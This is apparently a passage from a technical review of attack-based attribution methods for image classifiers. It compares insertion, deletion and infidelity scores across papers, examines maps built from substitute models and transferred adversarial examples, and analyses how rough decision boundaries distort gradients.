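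One published comparison reports that MIG and GRA outperform BIM on all models. It shows the results in a bar chart and gives no scores in the text. The AttEXplore++ insertion scores are consistent with this claim, but BIM is an easy baseline to beat, and MIG would lose to PGD on MaxViT-T.

The scores in ABE's larger comparison of attribution methods make transferability look less important. LA adds nothing for transferability, yet it scores higher than AttEXplore on insertion for four of the five models. Iterative Search Attribution (ISA), which alternates between raising and lowering the model's output, scores higher still.

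| Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MaxViT-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.533 / 0.063 | 0.315 / 0.057 | 0.270 / 0.042 | 0.490 / 0.196 | 0.337 / 0.098 |
| BIG | 0.484 / 0.054 | 0.291 / 0.047 | 0.227 / 0.037 | 0.568 / 0.187 | 0.471 / 0.113 |
| MFABA | 0.539 / 0.064 | 0.320 / 0.056 | 0.279 / 0.041 | 0.441 / 0.358 | 0.398 / 0.184 |
| AGI | 0.572 / 0.058 | 0.501 / 0.051 | 0.397 / 0.042 | 0.645 / 0.198 | 0.500 / 0.085 |
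| AttEXplore | 0.619 / 0.044 | 0.504 / 0.033 | 0.443 / 0.028 | 0.616 / 0.158 | 0.524 / 0.077 |
| LA | 0.646 / 0.068 | 0.550 / 0.047 | 0.437 / 0.034 | 0.705 / 0.209 | 0.607 / 0.073 |
| ISA | 0.723 / 0.067 | 0.604 / 0.051 | 0.509 / 0.042 | 0.738 / 0.250 | 0.658 / 0.124 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.576 / 0.166 | 0.614 / 0.163 | 0.498 / 0.135 | 0.744 / 0.332 | 0.282 / 0.296 |

AttEXplore has a better deletion score than ISA on every model and than LA on every model except ViT-B/16. Its maps may therefore be better at finding pixels the model needs for its decision, while ISA's and LA's maps are better at finding pixels that are enough to produce that decision.

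A method can do well on insertion and poorly on deletion. Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from the feature maps of a convolutional layer, has the best insertion score of all 15 methods on ResNet-50 and MaxViT-T, but its deletion scores on the convolutional networks are about three times those of BIG, MFABA and AGI. The insertion metric may partly reward large, solid regions, which would also help any attack that smooths the map.

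On the three convolutional networks, MFABA's scores are almost identical to those of a plain saliency map, possibly because most of its map comes from gradients close to the original image, where the two methods measure nearly the same thing. Following an ordinary attack path therefore seems to add very little on these networks. AttEXplore and AGI gain much more over the saliency map, so how an attack chooses its gradients may matter more than crossing the decision boundary.

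ABE also covers object detection and text classification. On COCO, a set of photographs with several objects each, AttEXplore has the best insertion and deletion scores of the seven methods tested with an object detector. On the IMDb film reviews, AttEXplore and integrated gradients have similar insertion scores for both classifiers, but AttEXplore's deletion scores are worse, at 0.478 and 0.632 against 0.095 and 0.102 for integrated gradients.

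### Infidelity

The AttEXplore paper also reports infidelity, for which lower scores are better. AttEXplore has the lowest infidelity on Inception-v3 (3.728, against 3.839 for AGI) and on ResNet-50 (0.671, against 0.696 for the saliency map). On VGG-16 it scores 0.600, worse than BIG (0.498) and the saliency map (0.499).

These small differences may not mean much. A map of zeros predicts no change in output, so its infidelity is the average squared change in output. Any map with very small values will score about the same, regardless of how the attribution is distributed across the input.

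ABE's results suggest that some methods get good (low) infidelity scores because their maps contain small values. On MaxViT-T, eight of the 15 methods score between 0.56 and 0.59, including AttEXplore, AGI, BIG and Grad-CAM, which make quite different maps. The other seven score between 3.07 and 8.56. If Zhu and colleagues had rescaled each map to minimise its infidelity, no map could score worse than a map of zeros, so a map of zeros would score at least 8.56. All eight methods would then have to predict more than 90% of the squared change in the model's output, almost equally well. More likely, they did not rescale the maps, and the eight methods produce small values. Reporting the score of a map of zeros would settle the question.

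### An independent test with FAMPE

Yavari and colleagues, working outside Zhu's group, tested AttEXplore in their FAMPE paper, which was first released in October 2025 and has since been revised. They wrote their own version of the method from its published equations and ran it on 1,000 ImageNet images with the same five architectures. It had higher insertion scores than AGI, integrated gradients and two other methods on every model, although AGI had better deletion scores on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. AttEXplore's high insertion scores therefore do not depend on one group's code. Yavari and colleagues did not include PGD or BIM, so they did not test whether transferability explains those scores.

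Their own method changes which frequencies AttEXplore perturbs. It adds noise to the image and splits the result into low and high frequencies, choosing the cutoff so that the low band contains 90% of the image's spectral energy, excluding average brightness. It then multiplies the low band by a weight $\alpha$ and the high band by $1-\alpha$, with separate random factors for each band, and recombines them. Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves only the high band, which carries fine detail, while $\alpha = 1$ leaves only the low band, which carries coarse shape.

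As a control, Yavari and colleagues turned off the split between the bands. Insertion and deletion scores were then within 0.0026 of AttEXplore's on all five models, so other differences in the code are unlikely to explain FAMPE's results.

With the best fixed $\alpha$ for each architecture, FAMPE improves insertion on four models and ties on Inception-v3. The table shows its changes relative to AttEXplore, with the two localization measures in the last two columns. The brackets contain 95% bootstrap intervals, which Yavari and colleagues obtained by resampling the images 10,000 times and comparing the two methods on the same images each time.

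| Model | Best $\alpha$ | Insertion | Pointing game | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.4 | −0.0002 | −0.022 (−0.039 to −0.006) | −0.0004 (−0.0022 to 0.0014) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.7 | +0.0127 | +0.007 (−0.016 to 0.030) | +0.0059 (0.0017 to 0.0101) |
| VGG-16 | 0.8 | +0.0114 | −0.007 (−0.029 to 0.015) | −0.0070 (−0.0116 to −0.0024) |
| MaxViT-T | 0.1 | +0.0590 | +0.048 (0.011 to 0.086) | +0.0444 (0.0334 to 0.0558) |
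| ViT-B/16 | 0.8 | +0.0262 | +0.024 (−0.007 to 0.056) | −0.0031 (−0.0111 to 0.0051) |

The four insertion gains are statistically significant, but localization improves significantly in only three of the ten comparisons and worsens significantly in two. MaxViT-T is the only model on which all three measures clearly improve. The localization results therefore provide little independent support for the other insertion gains, though they do not disprove them.

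Yavari and colleagues chose the best $\alpha$ for each architecture on the same 1,000 images they used for the final scores. The bootstrap intervals do not account for this choice, so the small gains on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 look slightly more certain than they are. However, the values of $\alpha$ on either side of the best one also beat AttEXplore on all four improved models, so the choice is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

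FAMPE can also choose $\alpha$ separately for each image. It makes a rough map for each of 11 values and keeps the value whose map scores highest on a short insertion test. This raises the insertion score by a further 0.023 to 0.048, depending on the model, and puts it 24.4% above AttEXplore's on MaxViT-T. But compared with the fixed $\alpha$, localization improves significantly in only three of ten comparisons and gets worse in one. On Inception-v3, insertion rises, but both localization measures end up significantly below AttEXplore's. The extra insertion gain is therefore weak evidence of greater faithfulness.

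The cause of FAMPE's gains is somewhat unclear. The weight $\alpha$ changes both how much of the original image remains in each variant and how much noise each band receives. At $\alpha = 0.1$, for instance, the broad patterns keep only about a tenth of their strength. Yavari and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not separate these effects.

The best $\alpha$ varies greatly between architectures, but it does not separate convolutional networks from transformers. The two transformers, MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16, are near opposite ends of the range. This suggests that a good map depends on fitting the perturbation to the target model. The variation is harder to reconcile with the idea that the most useful perturbations work across many models, although Yavari and colleagues did not measure transfer.

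### Comparing scores between papers

Insertion scores for the same method on the same architecture vary widely between papers.

| Method and model | AttEXplore++ paper | ABE paper | FAMPE paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, Inception-v3 | 0.1976 | 0.533 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients, Inception-v3 | 0.2274 | 0.321 | 0.1990 |
| AttEXplore, Inception-v3 | 0.4614 | 0.619 | 0.5316 |
| AttEXplore, MaxViT-T | 0.5882 | 0.616 | 0.3829 |
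| AGI, MaxViT-T | 0.6079 | 0.645 | 0.2928 |

Yavari and colleagues attribute such differences to the choice of images, preprocessing, step size and replacement value. We therefore learn little from comparing a new method's score with a baseline copied from another paper.

The ranking of methods can also differ between papers. AGI outperforms AttEXplore on MaxViT-T in both papers by Zhu and colleagues but does worse than it in Yavari and colleagues' tests. On Inception-v3, the saliency map scores below integrated gradients in the AttEXplore++ paper and far above it in the ABE paper, although the two papers share four authors from the same university.

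The saliency map's infidelity on Inception-v3 also differs between papers, from 4.078 in the AttEXplore paper to 176.11 in the ABE paper, while integrated gradients' infidelity differs only from 66.5 to 88.8. This suggests that the researchers computed the saliency map differently. A difference in scale could explain the gap in infidelity scores but not the gap in insertion scores, which depend only on the order of the pixels. One version may have kept the signs of the gradients while another took absolute values, as the original saliency method does. Keeping the signs would put pixels with large negative gradients at the bottom of the ranking instead of near the top.

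The ranking of attacks also changes between papers. On Inception-v3, PGD ranks above the momentum, resizing and translation attacks in the AttEXplore paper but below all three in the AttEXplore++ paper.

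## When the adversarial example really comes from a substitute model

Zhu and colleagues run every attack in AttEXplore++ on the target model, so their scores do not measure how good a map is when the attack comes from another model. This gap matters most to people who cannot compute the target's gradients and have to attack a substitute. An attack-based map needs a path and the gradients along it, and the two can come from different models.

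### Four ways to combine a path with gradients

Let $f$ be the target's score for the class it predicts and $h$ the substitute's score for the same class. An attack on either model produces a path $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$. The map adds up each step times the gradient of $f$ if the target supplies the gradients, or of $h$ if the substitute does. With small steps, the map's entries sum to approximately $f(x_T)-f(x_0)$ with the target's gradients and $h(x_T)-h(x_0)$ with the substitute's, whichever model was attacked. *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (Huang and Kong, 2022) uses the same fact to integrate gradients along random zigzag paths.

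An attribution map explains the model whose gradients it uses. The model that shapes the path determines only which change to the image the map explains.

Suppose the target and the substitute are linear models with features $a$ and $b$. The target's score is $2a + b - 2$ and the substitute's is $a - 2b + 2$, and each model predicts the class when its score is positive. Both give the input $(1, 1)$ a score of 1. An attack may change each feature by up to 0.4.

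An attack on the substitute lowers $a$ and raises $b$, moving the input to (0.6, 1.4). The substitute's score falls from 1 to −0.2, so its prediction changes, but the target's score falls only to 0.6. An attack on the target lowers both features, moving the input to (0.6, 0.6). The target's score falls to −0.2, while the substitute's rises to 1.4.

| Model attacked | Model supplying gradients | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Change the map accounts for |
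|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Target | −0.8 | −0.4 | Target, 1 to −0.2 |
| Substitute | Target | −0.8 | 0.4 | Target, 1 to 0.6 |
| Substitute | Substitute | −0.4 | −0.8 | Substitute, 1 to −0.2 |
| Target | Substitute | −0.4 | 0.8 | Substitute, 1 to 1.4 |

A negative score means the attack's change to that feature lowered the class score. All four maps are exactly complete because the models are linear.

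The white-box map in the first row ranks $a$ above $b$, as it should, because the target gives $a$ twice the weight.

Using the target's gradients on the substitute's path gives scores of the right size but flips the sign of $b$'s score. A larger $b$ supports the target's decision. Because the attack raised $b$, its score is positive, and negating the map to show support for the class makes $b$ seem to count against it. The map describes the attack's changes correctly, but a reader could easily draw the wrong conclusion about $b$. The map also accounts for a drop of only 0.4 in the target's score and doesn't show what would change the target's decision. On a deep network, the sizes of the scores could also differ, because the substitute's path passes through different images.

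Anyone who can compute the target's gradients could attack the target directly, so using a substitute needs a reason. One possible reason is that a smoother model can be easier to attack. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) found cases in which corrupting the training data using a substitute did more damage than a direct attack on the target. They cite similar reports for adversarial examples, which they explain by noting that a direct attack can get stuck in poor local optima.

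Another option is to estimate the target's gradients. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) does this without backpropagation and uses the estimates to explain a decision by GPT-Vision. But someone with good estimates could also use them to attack the target, and would then not need a substitute.

Someone without access to the target's gradients would realistically use the substitute for both the path and the gradients. In the example, this reverses the ranking and puts $b$ first. The resulting map explains the substitute perfectly, but nothing in it comes from the target.

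*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) discusses a deliberate version of this problem, in which researchers added an extra network to a language model. The network's outputs were uniform, so it did not affect predictions, but its gradients were large for particular tokens, and gradient-based maps reflected them. A substitute model's gradients also have no guaranteed connection to the target's decision, even though nobody designs the substitute to mislead in this way.

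The remaining combination adds up the substitute's gradients along the path of an attack on the target. This can make sense because some attacks find the target's decision boundary using only its outputs, not its gradients. The resulting map shows how the substitute responds to changes that affect the target's prediction. In the example, its scores add up to +0.4 because the substitute's confidence rises while the target's prediction changes. A sum with the wrong sign suggests that the two models rely on different features.

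### When a transferred attack crosses the target's boundary

In the example, let $t$ be the size of the change to each feature. The target's score is $1-3t$ under the white-box attack and $1-t$ under the transferred attack. The white-box attack therefore crosses the target's boundary once $t$ exceeds 1/3, while the transferred attack needs $t$ to exceed 1.

Transfer can also work in only one direction. An attack on the target raises the substitute's score to $1+t$, so it never crosses the substitute's boundary. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, discuss earlier findings that real transfer rates also change when two models swap roles.

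**Distance between boundaries.** Tramèr and colleagues measure how far an image has to move in a direction $d$ before a model changes its prediction. The inter-boundary distance is the difference between two models' values:

$$|\mathrm{MinDist}_d(f_1,x) - \mathrm{MinDist}_d(f_2,x)|.$$

For neural networks that recognise digits, the average Euclidean distance to the attacked model's boundary was 1.64 in the adversarial direction. The second model's boundary was 0.32 from the first on average, or 0.63 if the second model had been trained to resist adversarial examples. These gaps are absolute values, so they don't show which boundary comes first. But even 1.64 plus 0.63 is well below the attacks' perturbation size of 5, which left plenty of room to go past both boundaries.

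MFABA stops as soon as the predicted label changes. This is reasonable when it attacks the target, but on a substitute it could stop just short of the target's boundary. Continuing past the substitute's boundary can help the example reach the target's, whereas continuing adds no information about other models when the attack runs on the target itself. In the linear example, the attack has to go three times as far as the substitute's boundary, so those two models are much less alike than the digit networks.

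*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that the decision boundaries of several image classifiers align well with each other. However, it plots them on a plane through a single photograph, and boundaries that match on that plane can still diverge in the many other directions an attack might take.

Transfer rates on photographs are a better guide. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, switching from BIM to GRA with ResNet-50 as the substitute raises the success rate from 17.7% to 81.9% on Inception-v3 and from 7.5% to 46.3% on ViT. Transferability-enhancing attacks therefore make a substitute's map more useful, because the path is more likely to reach a change in the target's decision, although more than half of the GRA examples still fail on ViT.

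A more precise attack on the substitute can also transfer worse. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step, fools the substitute, ResNet-50, 49.2% of the time, while BIM, which takes ten small steps, fools it 99.6% of the time. But the one-step method fools Inception-v3 32.8% of the time, nearly twice BIM's rate. Attribution therefore involves a tradeoff, because small steps bring a map closer to completeness but may also fit the path more closely to the substitute.

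**Gradient alignment.** Demontis and colleagues estimate how much a transferred attack raises the target's loss. Write $g$ for the gradient of the target's loss at the image and $\hat g$ for the substitute's. If the attack can move a Euclidean distance of $\epsilon$, its best step on the substitute points along $\hat g$. To a first approximation, the target's loss then changes by

$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g^T g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert_2} = \epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2\cos\theta,$$

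where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack has $\cos\theta = 1$. Transfer therefore depends on how well the gradients line up and on how sensitive the target is in the first place.

In the linear example, the two models' gradients are perpendicular, so $\cos\theta = 0$ and a Euclidean attack on the substitute leaves the target's score unchanged at any distance. Suppose the attack lowers $a$ by 0.1 and raises $b$ by 0.2. With the target's gradients, the attributions are −0.2 for $a$ and 0.2 for $b$. They sum to zero, so the map satisfies completeness, but it looks informative even though the target's output has not changed.

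Sign steps do better here because they ignore the relative sizes of the substitute's gradients. Let $w$ be the share of the target's total absolute gradient that lies on features where the two gradients have the same sign. For a sign step of size $\epsilon$, the change becomes

$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)\,g_i = \epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1(2w-1).$$

The models in the example agree on the sign of $a$, which accounts for two-thirds of the target's gradient, so $w = 2/3$ and $2w-1 = 1/3$. The transferred attack therefore has to go three times as far as the white-box attack.

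Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on images of the digits 8 and 9, using several kinds of classifier. They trained targets and substitutes on separate sets of 5,900 images and never queried the targets. When two models' gradients were better aligned, their perturbations were more similar and the transferred attacks came closer to matching white-box attacks. Both relationships were statistically significant, and similar results held for malware detection. Attacks made on simpler, more strongly regularised substitutes generally transferred better, even when the substitutes were trained on only a fifth of the data.

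This advice is about transfer, though, and a simpler substitute will not necessarily give a more faithful map. Someone who needs a substitute also cannot compute the alignment, because that requires the target's gradients.

Katzir and Elovici argue that whether an adversarial example transfers depends only on the target model's decision boundary. The example transfers if the original and altered images lie on different sides of it. This is true almost by definition and is compatible with the other two accounts. Gradient alignment and gradient size help predict where the target's boundary lies, while the inter-boundary distance measures it directly.

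For their more informative experiment, they trained one digit classifier as the substitute and 100 targets that differed from it only in their random starting weights. They then made 100 adversarial examples for each of 1,000 images and measured the proportion of targets each example fooled. The standard deviation of this proportion averaged 0.02 among examples made from the same image, compared with 0.18 across all examples. Whether an attack transferred therefore depended much more on the image than on the particular perturbation. All the examples lay very close to the substitute's decision boundary, so attacks that go further past it could behave differently.

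Katzir and Elovici conclude that attackers cannot reliably predict whether a particular example will transfer, which is a serious problem if one failure exposes them. It is much less serious for someone who wants an explanation, because they can check with one query whether the target's prediction has changed at the final image on the path. This check does not show whether the map attributes the change to the right features.

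### Do models that share adversarial examples share attributions?

Demontis and colleagues' alignment measure also measures how similar two saliency maps are, because the gradient of the loss is a saliency map with its signs kept. If attacks transferred well only when alignment was high, a substitute whose attacks transfer well would have a saliency map much like the target's.

However, an attack can transfer without very good alignment. In the linear approximation, an attack that can move $k$ times as far as a white-box attack needs to will cross the target's boundary whenever $\cos\theta$ is above $1/k$. For $k = 5$, a cosine just above 0.2 is enough. A successful transfer is therefore weaker evidence that the two maps are similar when the budget is larger.

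More than one perturbation can transfer between the same two models, so transfer does not identify a single set of pixels. For a pair of fully connected digit networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of about 44 mutually perpendicular perturbations that fooled the first network, and about 25 of these also fooled the second. For a pair of convolutional networks, only about two of 15 such perturbations transferred. An attribution map that uses one transferable adversarial example as its baseline could look completely different from a map that uses another.

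#### Attacks guided by a substitute's attributions

Attacks that use the substitute's attributions give better evidence that the target shares them. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces the NAA attack, which scores the neurons in a middle layer of the substitute by their contribution to its output. It then changes the image so that neurons supporting the correct class contribute less and those opposing it contribute more. If the target relied on quite different features, these changes should do little to fool it.

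It helps a lot. The table gives success rates for attacks made on Inception-v3.

| Attack | How it treats the substitute's neurons | Inception-v4 | ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | Ignores them and attacks the output | 41.1% | 32.7% |
| NRDM | Treats all as equally important | 61.3% | 50.8% |
| FIA | Weights each by its activation times its gradient | 83.2% | 71.6% |
| NAA | Weights each by its attribution | 85.0% | 77.1% |

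The jump from NRDM to FIA suggests that the features that matter to one network often matter to the other. But NRDM ignores whether a neuron supports or opposes the class, so some of the gain may come from FIA accounting for this. The results also concern internal features, and two networks could both rely on a feature such as an ear while responding most strongly to different pixels in it.

Huang and Kong's attack, TAIG, moves each pixel against the sign of its integrated gradient on the substitute. They report strong transfer and argue that networks trained for the same task probably use similar key features. As direct evidence, they show that the integrated-gradients maps of three networks look alike for one photograph. This evidence is weak because it rests on a single image judged by eye, and maps can look alike just because they all follow the outline of an object.

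TAIG's success is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the attack uses only the signs of the scores, not their sizes. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is never negative, so a pixel's score has the same sign as its average gradient over darker copies of the image. Any other ranking of the pixels with the same signs would produce the same attack.

The substitute in the linear example could instead be $a + 2b - 2$. It also gives the input a score of 1, and a sign attack on it lowers both features exactly as a white-box attack on the target does, so every adversarial example made this way transfers as well as a white-box one. The cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.8. However, the substitute's map is (−0.4, −0.8) and the target's is (−0.8, −0.4), so the maps still rank the features in opposite order.

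Ren and colleagues similarly distinguish explanations, which depend mainly on the size of the product of the gradient and the path, from transferable attacks, which depend more on the gradient's sign. They averaged integrated gradients over six arbitrary baselines, which is a legitimate way to explain a model. Used as an attack, this average fooled the substitute itself, ResNet-18, only 18.6% of the time. Such an attack can fail because the difference between image and baseline is sometimes negative, which reverses the gradient's sign.

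The finished attack, MuMoDIG, succeeds 73.9% of the time on average against other models and defences, compared with 50.8% for MIG. Most of that gain came after random image transformations were added and unsuitable paths were removed. Using several darker baselines without these changes gave 56.4%. The improvement is therefore mostly evidence of good attack design, and only slight evidence that models share attributions.

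These doubts also apply to evaluations that judge maps by transfer. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* made saliency maps on two substitutes, used the maps to guide attacks on four other networks, and treated higher success rates as a sign of better explanations. Good maps may capture features that models share, as the paper suggests, but a map that left out everything specific to its own model might do even better on this test and would be less faithful to that model.

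#### Accurate models with different maps

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that two models can agree on every label and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. For any two-class model that predicts by the sign of its score, and any bounded, continuous, piecewise differentiable function $g$, there is a second model that assigns the same labels as the first but has the gradient of $g$ everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin band around the decision boundary.

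Suppose the original score is $x$, so the model predicts the positive class when $x > 0$, and let $g(x) = \sin(10x)$. The new score is $g(x) + 2$ where $x$ is positive and $g(x) - 2$ where $x$ is negative, with a steep ramp near zero joining the two pieces. It has the same sign as $x$. Adding a constant does not change a gradient, so outside the ramp the new score has the same gradient as $g$, which swings between −10 and 10.

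These two models have the same decision boundaries, so every adversarial example that fools one also fools the other. Transfer can therefore be perfect even when the saliency maps are completely different. This result is stronger than that of the linear examples because it holds for all inputs and constrains neither the signs nor the sizes of the gradients.

A smooth score is constant along its decision boundary, so any nonzero gradient there is perpendicular to the boundary. Two models with the same boundary therefore have gradients in the same direction on it. Their boundary-based saliency maps could agree even when their ordinary saliency maps do not. But MFABA and similar attack-based methods take many of their gradients before the attack reaches the boundary, and real substitutes do not have exactly the target's boundary.

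The theorem shows only what is possible. To see what happens in practice, Black and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets, varying only the random seed, and compared their saliency maps. For tabular data, they measured the overlap between the models' five most important features. For images, they used structural similarity, which equals 1 when two images are identical. As a baseline, they compared one model's maps of different inputs.

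| Dataset | Measure | Same input, different models | Different inputs, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Top-5 overlap | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Seizure | Top-5 overlap | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Warfarin dosing | Top-5 overlap | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Taiwanese Credit | Top-5 overlap | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Adult (income) | Top-5 overlap | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Structural similarity | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Colon tissue | Structural similarity | 0.82 | 0.18 |

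How closely two networks' attribution maps agree varies widely. Two networks trained on colon tissue give very similar maps of the same image. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, two networks' maps of the same picture are less alike than one network's maps of different pictures. Networks in both groups are about 92% accurate. The seizure networks are about 98% accurate, yet their top five features barely overlap. High accuracy is therefore no reason to expect a substitute's map to resemble the target's.

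These networks should make unusually good substitutes because they share the target's architecture and training data. A substitute built without that information would probably agree less with the target. But the comparison covers only plain saliency maps, which take one gradient at the original input. Attack-based maps might agree more, since they average over several points and sometimes reach the boundary.

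Black and colleagues found that when the maps of several networks are averaged, the averages from two groups of networks become more alike as the groups grow. A group of substitutes could therefore be preferable to a single one, because the resulting map depends less on which network someone happened to train. But the averaged map may leave out an unusual feature that the target relies on, and consistency between groups would not reveal the omission.

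### Testing one model's maps on another

The direct test is to make an attribution map on one model and score it on another. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) does this for many image classifiers. It makes 28-by-28 heatmaps with iGOS++ and computes their insertion and deletion scores on other networks. A second attribution method, Score-CAM, gives similar trends.

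The choice of substitute affected the insertion results, in which networks of the same type were more similar to each other than to other types. But maps made with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, had significantly lower insertion scores on older convolutional networks, so one convolutional network is not necessarily a good substitute for another. Transformers trained by distillation, meaning they learned from another network's outputs, were closer to convolutional networks than other transformers were.

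That last result suggests that someone with query access could improve a substitute by training it on the target's own outputs, as in the early transfer-based attacks on commercial classifiers. But the experiment did not test this for explanations, and Black and colleagues' theorem shows that a substitute can copy the target's labels without copying its gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues' boundary measurements and the cross-tested heatmaps both show that models have a lot in common, but neither tests an attack-based map. iGOS++ and Score-CAM do not follow an adversarial attack across a decision boundary. Their maps are also coarse, so two models may agree on which part of an image matters while disagreeing about individual pixels, and attack-based maps depend much more on individual pixels.

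*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) compares an original network with a "bilinear surrogate" that relies on the pixels more evenly. It applies DeepLift, an attribution method that involves no attack, to the networks' hidden layers. Averaged over the ImageNet models, the surrogate's insertion score was 2.14% higher, which is better, but its deletion score was 11.8% higher, which is worse. The comparison measures faithfulness to the original network only if the scores come from that network. Even then, a surrogate built to resemble the original is a much easier case than an independent model.

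No published experiment seems to have made attack-based maps on a substitute model and scored them on a separate target. The evidence for such maps is therefore still indirect, and much of it concerns labels, gradient signs or internal features rather than how a target ranks pixels.

A useful experiment would make all four maps for each image with the same attack and score them on the target. Comparing the two maps that use the target's gradients would show the effect of the path, and comparing the two that follow the substitute's path would show the effect of the gradients. It would also help to report results separately for images on which the transferred attack did and did not change the target's prediction, because an average over both could hide a large difference.

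The experiment should also include RISE, which, like scoring a map, needs only the target's outputs. A substitute's map would be worth using only if it scored better than RISE's map or reached a similar score with far fewer queries.

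## How a rough decision boundary affects the gradients

Someone who can compute the target model's gradients doesn't need a substitute model, but might still prefer an attack designed to transfer. Zhu and colleagues' reason is that decision boundaries are rough, so an ordinary white-box attack may cross the boundary at an accidental weak spot, and the attribution map would then reflect that weak spot.

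### The overfitting argument

Zhu and colleagues argue in AttEXplore++ that boundaries are often rough because training images lie far from them and fill only a small part of the space of possible images. If the boundary bulges towards an image, a white-box attack will tend to find the bulge, and the attribution map will credit the pixels whose changes lead there. In AttEXplore, Zhu and colleagues call this overfitting and expect examples that can cross several models' boundaries to avoid it.

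An image may be far from the decision boundary in most directions but extremely close to it in a few. Wang and colleagues, who proposed BIG, searched for the nearest adversarial example to each of their ImageNet images on an ordinary ResNet-50 and found one for 72% of them. The average Euclidean distance was 0.548, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread over the roughly 150,000 values in an image, that is a typical change of about a third of one brightness level out of 255. These close crossings could be the bulges that Zhu and colleagues worry about, but they are also part of how the network classifies.

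The AttEXplore paper gives another argument for robust maps, based on how people test attribution. When a test keeps only the important pixels, many parts of the network that the full image would activate stay inactive. The paper describes this as a slight shift of the decision boundary and concludes that attribution should cope with such shifts. This is a good reason to expect robust maps to do well on insertion, which starts from a heavily altered image, but a weaker reason to think they explain the decision about the original image.

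### Measuring roughness

One measure of roughness is curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, use the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. A large eigenvalue, positive or negative, means that the gradient changes quickly in the corresponding direction. They estimate the Hessian's effect on a direction $z$ from two gradients:

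$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x+hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h}.$$

The distance $h$ sets the scale of the measurement. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the exact second derivatives of its scores are zero almost everywhere, even if the gradient jumps at every border between linear regions. A larger $h$ includes those jumps in the measurement.

Curvature limits how much a saliency map can change between nearby inputs. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, show that, to a first approximation, moving a distance $\delta$ changes the gradient by at most $\delta$ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian. But multiplying every score by ten multiplies the curvature by ten without moving the decision boundary, so comparisons between models should take the size of the gradient into account. Another option is to measure the angle between gradients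 at nearby points, which this rescaling doesn't change.

*Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) proposes a different measure. It takes random line segments between pairs of points and finds the average distance over which the difference between two classes' probabilities moves from one chosen value to another. The prediction changes gradually across a thick boundary. Thickness is a poor measure of shape, since a boundary can be thick or thin whether it is wavy or flat. The change in the gradient's direction is more relevant to attribution.

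### A ripple on a flat boundary

A very small irregularity in the boundary can have a large effect on the gradient. Take a model with two features and the score

$$f = a + 0.02\sin(100b),$$

which predicts the positive class when $f > 0$. Without the sine term, the boundary would be the straight line $a = 0$. The ripple moves it by at most 0.02. The gradient, however, is

$$\nabla f = (1,\; 2\cos(100b)),$$

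so the gradient in $b$ reaches 2, while the gradient in $a$ is always 1. A saliency map ranks $b$ above $a$ at two-thirds of all values of $b$, although $b$ can never change the score by more than 0.04.

The measured curvature depends heavily on the scale. The exact second derivative in $b$ reaches 200, but over a distance of $h = 1$ the formula gives at most 4, because the gradient varies between −2 and 2.

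Attack-based maps can have the same problem. Consider an attack that starts at $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0$ and lowers the score with ten sign steps of 0.05. Feature $a$ falls steadily to −0.1. Feature $b$ moves to −0.05, then to −0.10, and then alternates between these two values, because each step jumps over most of a ripple. The sum of absolute gradients times the step size gives the following map.

| Feature | Score in the map | Actual change in output |
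|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| $b$ | 0.58 | +0.01 |

The map ranks $b$ first, although the attack's changes to $b$ slightly raised the score they were supposed to lower. Much shorter steps would fix this without smoothing, because the attack would settle $b$ at the bottom of the nearest ripple and $b$'s attribution would approach its true contribution of 0.02. Roughness is therefore most misleading when an attack's steps are large compared with the irregularities.

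Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input also works. If the noise $\xi$ added to $b$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[2\cos(100(b+\xi))] = 2e^{-100^2\sigma^2/2}\cos(100b).$$

For $\sigma = 0.05$ the factor is $e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.000004, so the ripple practically disappears, while the gradient in $a$ is still 1. The noise has to be wide enough for this to work, since with $\sigma = 0.005$ the factor is 0.88 and the ripple is almost as strong as before.

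These figures assume infinitely many copies. With 20 random copies and $\sigma = 0.05$, the average gradient in $b$ typically has a magnitude of about 0.25, so $a$ still ranks clearly first.

### Whether the smoothed map is more faithful

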